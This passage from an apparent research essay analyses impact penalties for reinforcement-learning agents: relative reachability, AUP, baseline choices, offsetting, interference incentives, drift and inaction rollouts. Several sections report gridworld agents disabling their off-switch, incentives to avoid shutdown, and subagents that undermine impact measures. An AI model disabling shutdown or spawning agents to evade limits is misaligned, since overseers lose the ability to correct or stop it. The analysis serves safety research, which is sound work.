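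Under drift, the designer must also decide which rule to apply to the starting state. Suppose a robot is on the home bank of a river with a single bridge, and the two banks are the only targets. The robot stays at home, and a flood permanently destroys the bridge. If the designer evaluates both the starting state and the present state under today's rule, the far bank is unreachable from both and the penalty is 0. A natural alternative is to compute the reachabilities from the starting state once, at deployment, and store them. The stored value for the far bank is then 1 and today's value is 0, so the robot incurs a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = 0.5$ at every step because of the flood. This would give the robot a reason to shore up the bridge instead of running its errands, if doing so could prevent the penalty. Applying today's rule to both states avoids that problem, but it does not help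 in the sushi example, where the state changes and the rule stays the same.

### Comparing with a world where the agent never acted

In the second test world of Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on the conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should rescue the vase and then stay put. With the initial inaction baseline and discounted RR, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break, for a score of 0. This behavior is called offsetting, where the agent undoes the intended result of the task to return to the baseline.

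A rescued vase still carries a penalty because the vase is already broken in the baseline, where the agent can quickly reach any state with a broken vase. From the rescued state, the agent can still reach those states by putting the vase back, but that takes time. If it takes four steps, then with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the reachability is about 0.96 instead of 1. This shortfall is tiny, but it recurs at every step, and the agent can remove it by putting the vase back. Doing so loses no reward, because the agent already has its 50.

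Undiscounted RR avoided offsetting when it counted only losses. The rescue is reversible, so without a discount it causes no loss of reachability to offset. When the penalty also counted gains, every variant offset the rescue, because saving the vase makes states reachable that can't be reached from the baseline. Discounted AUP that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, which the experimenters attributed to convergence issues. The starting-state and stepwise baselines both did well in this world with every measure.

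The success of undiscounted RR depends on the environment's dynamics staying the same. Suppose the belt is the only thing that can break the vase, and it will stop for good tonight. From tomorrow, no state with a broken vase can be reached from the rescued state, but all of them can still be reached from the baseline, where the vase is broken. If half of the states have a broken vase, the penalty is up to 0.5 at every step from tomorrow. An agent that forecasts the change can avoid this penalty by putting the vase back on the belt this evening. By this reasoning from the definitions, drift can restore the incentive to offset even for the version of RR that passed the test.

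Another problem is that the total penalty depends on how long the run lasts. Suppose the robot has crossed the bridge before the flood, with 30 steps to go. In the baseline the robot is at home and can still reach the home bank, which the actual robot cannot, so RR is 0.5 at every remaining step. With $\beta = 10$, the penalty is 5 per step, or 150 in total, for an errand worth 3. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty equal to the discounted change in the deviation from one step to the next, so the total depends only on how far the final state is from the baseline. In the bridge example, this would replace the 30 penalties of 5 with a single penalty of about 5 when the bridge falls. The agent could still lower its total penalty by offsetting before the end.

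### Comparing with one skipped action

Turner introduced the stepwise baseline to stop offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, the penalty compares the agent's next action with doing nothing, so putting the vase back no longer reduces the penalty. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, at least when its outcome is certain.

To find out which parts of AUP mattered, Turner and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which they changed one design choice at a time. They used five gridworlds, one for each property they wanted:

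- In Options, the agent should not push a crate into a corner on its way to the goal.
- In Damage, it should not bump into a person who is pacing up and down.
- In Correction, it should not disable an off-switch. If it leaves the switch alone, the episode ends after two steps, before it can reach the goal.
- In Offset, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back.
- In Interference, it should not stop a pallet that is on its way to a worker.

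The agent got a reward of 1 for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters deducted 2 from its score, but the agent didn't see this deduction. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. AUP used 30 auxiliary reward functions. All the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment, except a standard Q-learner without a penalty and a "model-free" version of AUP, which learned from experience and compared only single steps. The RR agent used the initial inaction baseline and counted only losses.

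| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise, gains and losses) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| RR (initial inaction, losses only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
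| AUP with initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The baseline results agree with those from the sushi and vase worlds. The starting-state version stopped the pallet, and both agents with the initial inaction baseline put the vase back. Turner and colleagues expect RR would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses, which would mean the choice between states and reward functions matters less than these other two choices. They did not run that version. The tests also use only one gridworld for each property, and the gridworlds' rules never change.

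The stepwise baseline has remained in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it for an agent that imagines the consequences of its actions before taking them, and penalises only the negative consequences.

The weakness of the stepwise inaction baseline is that it removes the incentive for good offsetting as well as bad. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of a car that has to drive along a straight road. The agent accelerates to set off, and the car then keeps its speed by default. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. A penalty that looks ahead can count the collision when the agent accelerates, but the agent incurs that penalty whether or not it later brakes. When the car reaches the light, it will run the light if the agent does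 nothing, so the agent has no reason to stop and may even incur a penalty for stopping. The initial inaction baseline compares with a car that never moved, so it gives the agent a reason to brake. The paper on future tasks makes the same argument with an agent that should close a door it had to open.

Braking at the light undoes a step the agent needed to take toward its goal, whereas putting the vase back undoes the goal itself. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues propose using the initial inaction baseline, which permits both, and protecting the goal through the task reward. The agent would get a reward of 1 for every step the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for rescuing it. In the example above, putting the vase back reduces the penalty by at most about 0.4 per step at $\beta = 10$, so this reward would be enough to keep the agent from doing it.

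Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks to rewarding the agent after it completes the task. First, states after completion can have side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore them. Second, many tasks have no distinct state of completion. Third, an agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They would prefer a baseline built from a causal graph of the environment, under which the agent may not undo the causal consequences of the goal but may undo other effects. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked this out for tasks without a distinct goal state.

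A simpler compromise, also from Vika, is to restart the initial inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline is a world where the agent rescued the vase and then did nothing. Between rewards, the agent still has a reason to clean up after itself. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real achievements, and catching delayed effects still requires simulating futures at each restart. Restarting also helps under drift, because the designer does not have to reconstruct what an idle agent would have experienced through months of changing rules. It also limits the harm that Naiff and Goel foresee from reversing old changes that other people may since have built plans around.

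### Splitting a loss between the action and everything else

A short calculation shows exactly what the stepwise baseline leaves out. Let $s_t$ be the state before the agent acts, $s_{t+1}$ the state after its action, and $s'_{t+1}$ the state after a no-op. For any target $y$, adding and subtracting the same term gives

$$R_t(s_t;y) - R_{t+1}(s_{t+1};y) = \underbrace{\big[R_t(s_t;y) - R_{t+1}(s'_{t+1};y)\big]}_{\text{lost under the no-op anyway}} + \underbrace{\big[R_{t+1}(s'_{t+1};y) - R_{t+1}(s_{t+1};y)\big]}_{\text{added by the action}}.$$

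The left side is the total loss of reachability during the step. Stepwise RR uses only the second bracket, sets it to zero if it is negative, and averages over targets. The first bracket is attributed to the environment. Summed over a run, the left side equals reachability at the start minus reachability at the end, so each bit of lost reachability is counted in one bracket or the other. The identity follows from the definitions and holds for both frozen and forward-looking reachability.

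Now suppose the robot crosses the bridge at step 1 and works on the far bank. The bridge is gone from step 20, so step 19 is the last chance to go back. When the robot crosses, it can still return, so the second bracket is 0 for both banks. At step 19, home has reachability 1. Afterwards it has reachability 0, whether the robot works through that step or does nothing, so the first bracket for home is 1 and the second is 0. The robot is stranded, but its total penalty for the run is zero.

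Even with a perfect forecast, the forward-looking calculation registers the loss at the right moment but counts it as caused by the environment, because a robot standing idle on the far bank would also have missed the last crossing. The actual robot, however, was on the far bank only because it had crossed earlier. This is a case of exposure, in which the environment causes the loss, but only because of the state the agent's earlier action led to.

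The table gives RR per step after the bridge has gone, before multiplying by $\beta$.

| Baseline | Robot had stayed at home | Robot had crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, both states under today's rule | 0 | 0.5 |
| Starting state, with stored reachabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Initial inaction | 0 | 0.5 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 |

Only the stepwise baseline fails to penalise the stranded robot, and only the stored reachabilities penalise the robot that never left home. The initial inaction baseline and the starting state under today's rule therefore give the most sensible results in this example. In other settings, they cause offsetting and interference, respectively.

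One might instead penalise the whole left side by comparing each new state with the one just before it. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner says he finds this idea attractive but that it creates a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The incentive arises because the left side of the identity includes everything that would be lost under the no-op. An agent about to be switched off would lose almost everything, so it could greatly lower its penalty by preventing the shutdown.

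The identity also needs care when the agent itself changes the rule. When the agent deletes old backups to free disk space, for example, the designer might compute one table $R_{t+1}$ from the rule that holds after the deletion and use it for both branches. Later edits then look irreversible in both, so the second bracket is 0 and the deletion is not penalized. The no-op branch needs its own rule, because the backups would still exist there. The earlier advice to apply the same rule to both branches covers uncertainty about the outside world, but not the agent's own effects on the rule. The easiest fix is to include in the state whatever the agent can alter, such as whether the backups exist.

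### When an agent has a reason to interfere

So far "interference" has been an informal word. Krakovna and colleagues made it precise in the 2020 paper. Remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward $r_{aux}$, meaning whatever the designers add to protect the environment. An impact penalty is a negative auxiliary reward. The value of a policy $\pi$ from the starting state is then

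$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{aux}(s_k)\right].$$

Suppose an agent has no task, and let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some other policy has a higher value than $\pi'$. Without a task, the agent should gain nothing by departing from the baseline, so any gain must come from interference.

In their smallest example, the world has two states. By default it moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and can never return, but the agent can hold it in $x_0$. The auxiliary reward measures the agent's ability to complete a future task, which is either to reach $x_0$, chosen with probability $F(0)$, or to reach $x_1$, chosen with probability $F(1)$. Holding the world in $x_0$ keeps both tasks possible but delays the second by one step. The agent therefore earns more auxiliary reward by interfering whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$.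 With $\gamma = 0.99$, it leaves the world alone only if the second task is at least 100 times as likely as the first.

Adding an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start removes the incentive to keep the sushi away from the customer. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the credit is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. Because the reference agent cannot reach the sushi, the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

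The proof for deterministic environments is short. Since $\max(n,n')$ is never smaller than $n'$,

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} \le \gamma^{n'}.$$

An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it has $n = n'$ and receives exactly $\gamma^{n'}$. No policy can do better on any task at any step, so summing over tasks and steps gives $W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$ for every $\pi$.

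With an inaction baseline, the RR penalty is never below zero, and in a deterministic world it is exactly zero for an agent that does nothing. A starting-state baseline can still penalize such an agent, because the world can move away from its starting state on its own.

Neither argument requires fixed dynamics. If the dynamics change on a set timetable that the agent cannot affect, $n$ and $n'$ depend on the time step, but the inequality holds at each one. (This extension is worked out here and is not in the paper.) If the agent can affect the dynamics, the reference agent's steps must follow the dynamics that would have held without the agent's influence. Otherwise, an agent that shores up the bridge also improves the reference agent's options, and both score higher than if the agent had done nothing.

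The experimental results are consistent with the proof. In the sushi world, an agent with a future-task reward but no baseline interfered in every episode; once the baseline was added, it never interfered. When a small neural network estimated the rewards, the agent averaged 0.64 interferences per episode without the baseline and 0.05 with it. However, the sushi world is deterministic, and the paper leaves random environments for later work.

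### Chance events in the two branches

Drift is often random, and the obvious way to simulate the agent's branch and the baseline branch, with a separate random draw in each, brings the interference incentive back. Suppose a route will be open tomorrow with probability 0.5, whatever the agent does. If the agent does nothing, its penalty should be zero. But with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ the route is open in the baseline and closed in the agent's branch, and RR records the loss of a target. In the other three combinations it records nothing, so the no-op has an average penalty of 0.25 for that target.

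If the route is open with probability $q$, independently in each branch, then the probability that it is open in the baseline and closed in the agent's branch is $q(1-q)$, which is largest at $q = 1/2$. At that value, with $\beta = 10$ and a fifth of all targets depending on the route, a penalty that counts only losses gives doing nothing an expected penalty of $10 \times 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ per step. Penalties that also count gains double this, because they include the case where the route is closed in the baseline and open in the agent's branch.

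A constant penalty for doing nothing might be tolerable, but the agent can lower this one. If it wedges the route open, the route is certain to be open in its own branch, and a penalty that counts only losses falls from 0.25 to 0.

The algorithm with the reference agent has the same flaw in non-deterministic environments because it draws the two agents' next states separately. Without a discount, an idle agent gets credit only when the route is open in both draws, which has probability $q^2 = 0.25$. An agent that holds the route open gets credit with probability $q = 0.5$. The conclusion, which was proved only for deterministic environments, is therefore false in this case.

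One remedy is to share random draws between the two branches. A single draw then decides whether the route is open in both, so the no-op's penalty is exactly zero. In a simulator, it is safer to attach each draw to an event, such as "the state of the route on day 5", than to start both branches from the same seed and take random numbers in order. With a shared seed, if the agent's action uses one extra random number, every later event in its branch gets a different draw. The other remedy is to compute the expected reachability in each branch before subtracting. The route has reachability 0.5 in both branches, so the difference is again zero.

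Comparing expected outcomes does not require a simulator that can replay the same chance events, but it can let losses and gains cancel, as in the earlier case of the storm and the two roads. In an example from the appendix to the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. Suppose a designer compared only the overall chance that the vase survives, which is 0.9 by default. An agent could then catch the vase whenever the person knocked it and break it in one ninth of the remaining cases without changing that chance. The appendix therefore suggests a stricter definition, under which doing nothing must be the best policy for every possible outcome of the random events.

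For chaotic environments, Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. Any two individual courses of events in such an environment look very different, but the probabilities of different kinds of weather, for example, barely change. In 2021 they knew of no penalty that compared probabilities. It is reasonable to use shared draws for a few large events that the agent cannot influence, such as whether the bridge falls, and expectations for everything too fine-grained to replay.

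### When doing nothing is unsafe

All of the above assumes that inaction is a sensible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for an agent driving a car on a winding road, a no-op at any moment results in a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car does not count as a loss. Lindner and colleagues add that the initial inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over driving from a person while the car is moving.

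The failure depends on whether the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose that the agent's ability, averaged over targets or auxiliary goals, is 0.9 after careful driving, 0.8 after driving and spilling the coffee, and 0.1 after a crash. With the crash as the baseline, both ways of driving are gains, so a penalty on losses is 0 for each and does not discourage spilling the coffee. AUP penalises both gains. Divided by the scale of 0.1, the changes are 8 for careful driving and 7 for spilling the coffee, and with $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalties are about 5.4 and 4.7. AUP therefore penalises careful driving more than spilling the coffee, and gives crashing the lowest penalty, 0. If the baseline is instead to follow the road, the penalties on losses are 0 for careful driving, 0.1 for spilling the coffee and 0.8 for crashing, which is the desired order.

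Drift can make a harmless no-op harmful. A greenhouse robot may be able to stand idle for days while the vents open by themselves. If the vent motor fails, the same inaction kills the plants, and from then on the robot has no reason to look after anything that the heat would destroy anyway. The first bracket of the identity measures how much reachability the no-op would lose in one step, so a sudden rise in its average means either that the environment is deteriorating or that the no-op is no longer safe.

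Researchers disagree about the purpose of the baseline. Lindner and colleagues say that it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues use it to filter out effects the agent did not cause, so it represents what happens by default, which may well be bad. The two views are closer if the default is a world without the agent. If nobody had deployed a driving agent, a person would have been driving. An agent that takes a no-op at the wheel is still present, and it would be blameless only if it were absent. The 2020 paper notes that this older notion of inaction, in which nobody switched the agent on, is hard to express as a policy.

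Several defaults can replace the no-op. Experts can write a safe default policy for the task, though this takes time and is not always feasible. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to show what would normally happen, and letting AUP improve on it. Overman and Bayati allow a different default action in each state, which can be the action that does least harm by some known measure, the action on which the overseers' scores vary least, or a designated "do nothing". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a proposal by Kosoy for a setting in which the agent can hand any decision to a human. The reference is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. Kosoy's proposal uses this reference to judge performance, not to penalise impact, but a designer could use "hand over to the human" as the default action in an impact penalty.

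A fixed default policy relies on a guess about the dynamics. "Follow the road" is a good baseline until the road leads to a washed-out bridge. The baseline is then a crash again, with the same two failures. One reason to prefer simple policies to trained ones is that they are easier to check after a change. A trained policy has learned what was normal under the old dynamics and may fail in less obvious ways. Handing over to a human adapts best, as long as the human notices the change and responds in time. That may be too much to assume for a car at speed, so the default might have to be slowing down and stopping at the side of the road.

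### Repairs and the off-switch

When a change in the environment's dynamics closes a route, people may well want the agent to reopen it. The penalty discourages this only if it counts gains in reachability as well as losses.

Suppose an AUP agent has ten auxiliary goals worth 5 each, and four of them depend on a mountain road. A landslide closes the road and lowers those four to 1. The total under the no-op, which is the penalty's scale, is now 34. If the agent clears the road, the four goals rise by 4 each, so the change is 16 and the scaled penalty is $0.67 \times 16/34$, about 0.32. If the agent had blocked the road itself when it was open, the change would also have been 16, but the scale would have been 50 and the penalty about 0.21. The agent is therefore penalized more for repairing the road than for blocking it. The cause is again the scale, which shrinks as drift lowers the goals'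 values, so AUP discourages repairs most where drift has done the most damage. A penalty that counts only losses is zero for the repair.

The argument for counting gains is that a penalty on losses alone lets an agent avoid shutdown without being penalized. In Turner's Correction world, the agents that counted only losses disabled the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested the same world with the initial inaction baseline and found that both RR and AUP agents disabled the switch when their penalties counted only losses, and left it alone when their penalties counted changes in both directions. This pattern did not hold in another test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck in place and the episode continues.

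The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna's experiments, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline, while Turner's starting-state agent disabled it unless $\lambda$ was above 1. The difference may be due to Krakovna's group tuning the weight separately for each penalty.

Penalising gains in the agent's own ability can also fail. Naiff and Goel report an analysis in which the agent may create a subagent that gains the ability in its place. A penalty on losses does not have this loophole, since a subagent's abilities do not make up for what the agent itself has lost.

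Clearing a road and disabling an off-switch look the same in terms of the identity, because both leave the agent with more options than the no-op would. No weight or discount can separate them. But the agent gains different options in each case, and a designer can use that difference. As Krakovna and colleagues note, the choice between counting only losses and counting all changes is independent of the other parts of the penalty, and a designer can make it separately for each target. The penalty could count only losses for roads, files and equipment, and changes in both directions for anything that bears on human control, such as whether the agent is still running tomorrow or which passwords it holds. Clearing the road would then incur no penalty, and disabling the switch would incur the full penalty.

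The drawback is that someone has to draw up the second list, when impact penalties were supposed to spare designers from listing what matters. Drift can also make the list wrong. A repaired network link may be ordinary equipment this month, but after a change to the company's systems, the agent could use it to keep running somewhere its off-switch does not reach.

Even with such a list, the penalty on losses only allows the agent to clear the road. Any incentive to clear it has to come from the task reward. That seems right when people have lived with the closure for some time, since they may have put a footpath or a market where the traffic used to run.

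## Charging for losses that come later

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot received no penalty for being stranded when the flood destroyed the bridge, although the flood could strand it only because it had crossed. In such cases of exposure, the agent acts before the loss occurs, so the designer has to decide when to penalize the loss and by how much.

### Why reachability misses a slow loss

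In the river crossing where the way back has a 0.05 probability of closing permanently at each step, the stepwise penalty is 0.05 for the near bank, or 0.025 when averaged over both banks. The robot receives this penalty only when it crosses, however long it then stays on the far bank.

That charge is correct for a robot that turns round at once, as the best policy for getting home would. But a robot that has crossed to do a job will stay for a while. If it heads back after 2 further steps, the route has to survive three draws instead of one, which has probability $0.95^3$, or about 0.86. The last column of the table is for a remedy described next.

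| Further steps on the far bank | Chance of being stranded | Stepwise charge for the near bank | Charge with inaction rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

The stepwise penalty catches some delayed effects. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. But if nothing can catch the vase, every state with it back on its shelf becomes unreachable as soon as the agent lets go, and RR penalizes their loss immediately. A vase that the agent puts on a conveyor belt is a harder case, because the agent could still lift it off and return it to the shelf. By RR's definition, reachability with a correct model therefore misses only losses that the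 agent could still prevent but may not.

AUP has the same gap. Turner and colleagues describe an agent whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and which will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, and the best policy for the auxiliary goal would do so. They calculate that the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is therefore only 1. If the penalty compared disabling the switch with actual shutdown, it would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their default discount of 0.996. This is why the version of AUP that compares only single steps disabled the switch in their Correction world.

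### Inaction rollouts

The usual remedy is the inaction rollout, a simulated future in which the agent does nothing from a given state on. The designer compares a rollout from the state after the action with one from the baseline state. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later point. Their planning agents modelled the action followed by no-ops up to step 9, and the length of the rollout did not affect the results as long as it included the relevant events.

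A comparison at one point misses whatever happens after that point, as Krakovna and colleagues object in the paper that introduced stepwise RR. They average over the whole rollout instead. For a target $y$, the rollout value of a state is

$$RV(s_t; y) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, R\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)};\, y\big),$$

where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after $k$ idle steps from $s_t$. RR then uses $RV$ wherever it used $R$:

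$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\big(RV(s'_t; y) - RV(s_t; y),\, 0\big).$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$ add up to 1, so $RV$ is the expected reachability of $y$ after the agent idles for a random number of steps. That number averages $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 at a rollout discount of 0.99 and 9 at 0.9.

Suppose the agent puts a vase on a belt and the vase breaks two steps later. An intact vase has reachability 1 at $k=0$ and $k=1$, and 0 from $k=2$ on. The rollout penalty is therefore $\gamma^2$, or about 0.98 at a discount of 0.99, while the penalty under plain undiscounted reachability is 0.

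The sum also has a step-by-step form. With time subscripts for drift, and an expectation for random events, it is

$$RV_t(s; y) = (1-\gamma)\,R_t(s; y) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[RV_{t+1}(s'; y)\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state after one no-op. The recursion printed in the paper, which is meant for deterministic environments, multiplies the second term by $1-\gamma$ as well. That appears to be a slip, because it does not match the sum that defines $RV$, and it would matter to anyone who copied it into code. In a world where nothing changes and $y$ is always reachable, the sum gives 1 and the printed recursion gives about 0.01. For the vase on the belt, the printed version charges about one millionth instead of 0.98, so it removes almost exactly the effects that rollouts are supposed to catch.

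For the river, the chance of getting home after $k$ idle steps on the far bank is $0.95^{k+1}$, and the rollout value of home is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, 0.95^{k+1} = \frac{0.95\,(1-\gamma)}{1 - 0.95\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 0.16. A robot that stays at home keeps both banks within reach, so crossing loses 0.84 for the near bank and 0.42 averaged over both. With $\beta = 10$ the penalty is 4.2, and the robot refuses an errand with a reward of 3. If the robot planned to turn back after 2 more steps, its real risk of being stranded would be 0.14, which would justify a penalty of about 0.7. The rollout calculates the penalty as if the robot crosses and then stands on the far bank for about a hundred steps. That is sensible if the robot might break down there, but it also stops the robot from making short visits.

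A designer could shorten the rollout to match the visit. With a rollout discount of 2/3, the simulated robot idles for 2 steps on average, and the penalty for the near bank falls to 0.14. With a discount of 20/21, it idles for 20 steps on average, and the penalty is 0.53. This is less than the 0.66 for a stay of exactly 20 steps because the risk levels off with time, so short stays lower the average more than long stays raise it. However, the formula uses the same rollout discount for every action, and other actions need a much longer rollout.

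### A file that can be restored for 30 days

Suppose an agent deletes a file to free disk space, the system keeps deleted files for 30 days, and each step is one day. With undiscounted reachability, the deletion incurs no penalty because the agent could restore the file at once. On day 30 the file is permanently lost, but the agent still incurs no penalty because the file would also have been lost if the agent had done nothing that day. Shredding the file would have incurred the full penalty immediately. If nobody restores the deleted file in time, both methods have the same result, and the agent can avoid the whole penalty by deleting the file instead of shredding it.

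With rollouts, the reachability of the file is 1 for the first 30 terms of the sum and 0 afterwards, so the penalty for the deletion is $\gamma^{30}$ for every target that needs the file. This penalty is 0.97 at a rollout discount of 0.999, 0.74 at 0.99 and 0.04 at 0.9. At 2/3, the discount that suited the short river visit, it is about five millionths. The discount horizon has to be long compared with the slowest deadline and short compared with the agent's own errands, and no single value works in a setting with both kinds of action.

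A deletion with a 30-day grace period may not deserve nearly the full penalty, because the owner might restore the file in time. The rollout keeps only the agent idle, while other people in the simulation go on behaving as the model predicts. If the owner checks the deleted files every month and restores a needed one nine times out of ten, the penalty with a discount factor of 0.99 falls from 0.74 to about 0.07. An accurate penalty therefore depends on a model of the owner as well as the file system. The penalty can also become inaccurate if the dynamics change later. If an administrator cuts the grace period from 30 days to 7 on day 10, the file is gone on day 10, but the agent was penalized for a loss on day 30, and the stepwise baseline never revises a past penalty.

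The penalty also isn't reduced if the agent repairs the damage. Suppose the agent realises with 18 days left that somebody needs the file. Restoring it is a gain compared with doing nothing, but a penalty on losses ignores gains, so the agent's total stays at 0.74. A penalty that also counts gains is worse. It adds $0.99^{18}$, about 0.83, for restoring the file, so an agent that deletes and restores it gets a total penalty of 1.57, more than twice that of an agent that deletes it and never restores it.

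### The door and the red light

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this missing credit with an example in their paper on future tasks. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. In the rollout from the open doorway, the vase breaks, so the agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

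Both failures occur in the example, depending on the reward for reaching the store. Suppose breaking the vase would make half of all targets unreachable, so that with $\beta = 10$ the penalty for opening the door is about 5. If the reward is below 5, the agent stays at home, although it could have gone without doing harm by closing the door behind it. If the reward is above 5, it goes and leaves the door open, because closing it takes time and doesn't reduce the penalty. No reward makes the agent both go and close the door, and changing $\beta$ only moves the threshold.

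Vika's red-light example has the same structure, with accelerating in place of opening the door and a pedestrian in place of the vase.

In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggests this example shows that penalties need information about what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad while a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Vika replies that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, and the deviation measure should determine how much each effect counts. Hitting a pedestrian would count for more than startling a pigeon because it removes more options. She seems to be right about the baseline, since the agent in the example fails to brake however heavily the measure weighs the pedestrian. Elsewhere in the thread, she grants that impact measures probably need some information about what things mean.

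Krakovna and colleagues conclude from the door example that designers should use the initial inaction baseline. This baseline compares the present with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Turner and colleagues had chosen the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting and to penalize each effect only once. Krakovna's group had also found stepwise RR among the best performers in its earlier gridworld experiments. Those experiments do not settle the dispute, because no test world required the agent to set a harm in motion and then stop it. Nobody appears to have run the door and red light examples as experiments.

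The designer can also compute the stepwise baseline from the previous state alone, an advantage Vika calls the Markov property. Initial inaction also requires the number of steps since the start. This advantage shrinks under drift, because forward-looking reachability requires the date or the regime with either baseline. With the stepwise baseline, the designer still avoids having to simulate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since deployment.

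Another argument against the stepwise baseline involves an agent that builds a second agent. Once this subagent exists, it keeps working whether or not its maker takes a no-op, so its later actions appear in both branches and cancel out. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that a subagent completely undermines every impact measure under the stepwise baseline, but that under initial inaction it makes no difference to "non-indexical" measures, which do not refer to the particular agent. RR and AUP do not get this guarantee because they measure what the particular agent can reach or achieve.

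The main objection to initial inaction disappears if the agent earns reward for every step in which the vase is whole. The other compromise, restarting the baseline at each task reward, needs more care with delayed losses. Suppose the agent deletes the file on day 0 and gets a reward on day 1 for freeing the disk. The new baseline starts from a state where the file is already in the bin, so the loss on day 30 occurs in both branches and adds no penalty. Vika therefore keeps inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the run. With 29 days left, the rollout on day 1 would give a penalty of about 0.75 at a discount of 0.99.

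### Charging for what the agent will actually do

Rollouts penalize the short river visit too heavily because they simulate a robot that never turns back. Vika suggests computing a single penalty at the start, by comparing a rollout of the agent's own policy with an inaction rollout. She proposed this to restore the Markov property to the initial inaction baseline, but it also helps with exposure. A robot that plans to head back after 2 further steps has a 0.14 probability of being stranded. Its loss relative to an idle robot, measured after the planned return and averaged over both banks, is 0.07, which gives a penalty of 0.7 at $\beta = 10$. For a robot that plans to stay 20 steps, the loss is 0.33 and the penalty is 3.3. With a reward of 3, the robot makes the short visit and declines the long one.

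A reader of the post asked how this would help with ordinary reinforcement learning, since the penalty now depends on the entire policy. Vika answered that the designer can pick a random number $N$, run both policies for $N$ steps, and compare the resulting states. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas inaction rollouts require only a prediction of what the no-op does in each state. If the dynamics drift, the model must also predict the future dynamics correctly. A penalty applied only at the start also can't adjust to delays, so if the job takes longer than planned, a robot penalized for staying 2 steps can stay for 20 without further penalty.

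Another option follows from the penalty on changes in the deviation, which Naiff and Goel describe. Let $D_t$ be the RR of the present state against the initial inaction baseline, using forward-looking reachability. At each step, charge the agent $\beta(D_{t+1} - D_t)$, and let the charge be negative when $D$ falls. Without a discount on reward, all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\,(D_{t+1} - D_t) = \beta\,(D_T - D_0) = \beta\, D_T,$$

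since $D_0 = 0$. In the river, $D$ rises to 0.025 when the robot crosses. If the route closes, $D$ jumps to 0.5 and stays there, and if the robot gets home, it returns to 0. The expected total is therefore half the chance of being stranded, times $\beta$. This gives the same 0.7 and 3.3 as before, but the designer does not need to know the robot's plan. Every extra step on the far bank adds to the expected charge, so a robot whose job overruns has a reason to go home.

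The same rule handles the door correctly. The total penalty is 5 if the vase breaks and zero if the agent closes the door in time, so a small reward is enough to make the agent go to the store and close the door behind it. The penalty is also zero if the agent restores the deleted file before the deadline. The rule has two gaps. If the run ends on day 5, the file is still recoverable and $D_T$ is zero, so the last step needs an inaction rollout to account for later effects. And because the agent gets credit for returning to the baseline, it may still put a rescued vase back on the belt unless the task reward prevents this. These results follow from the definitions, and no experiment seems to have tested the rule under drift.

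### Waiting for the price to fall

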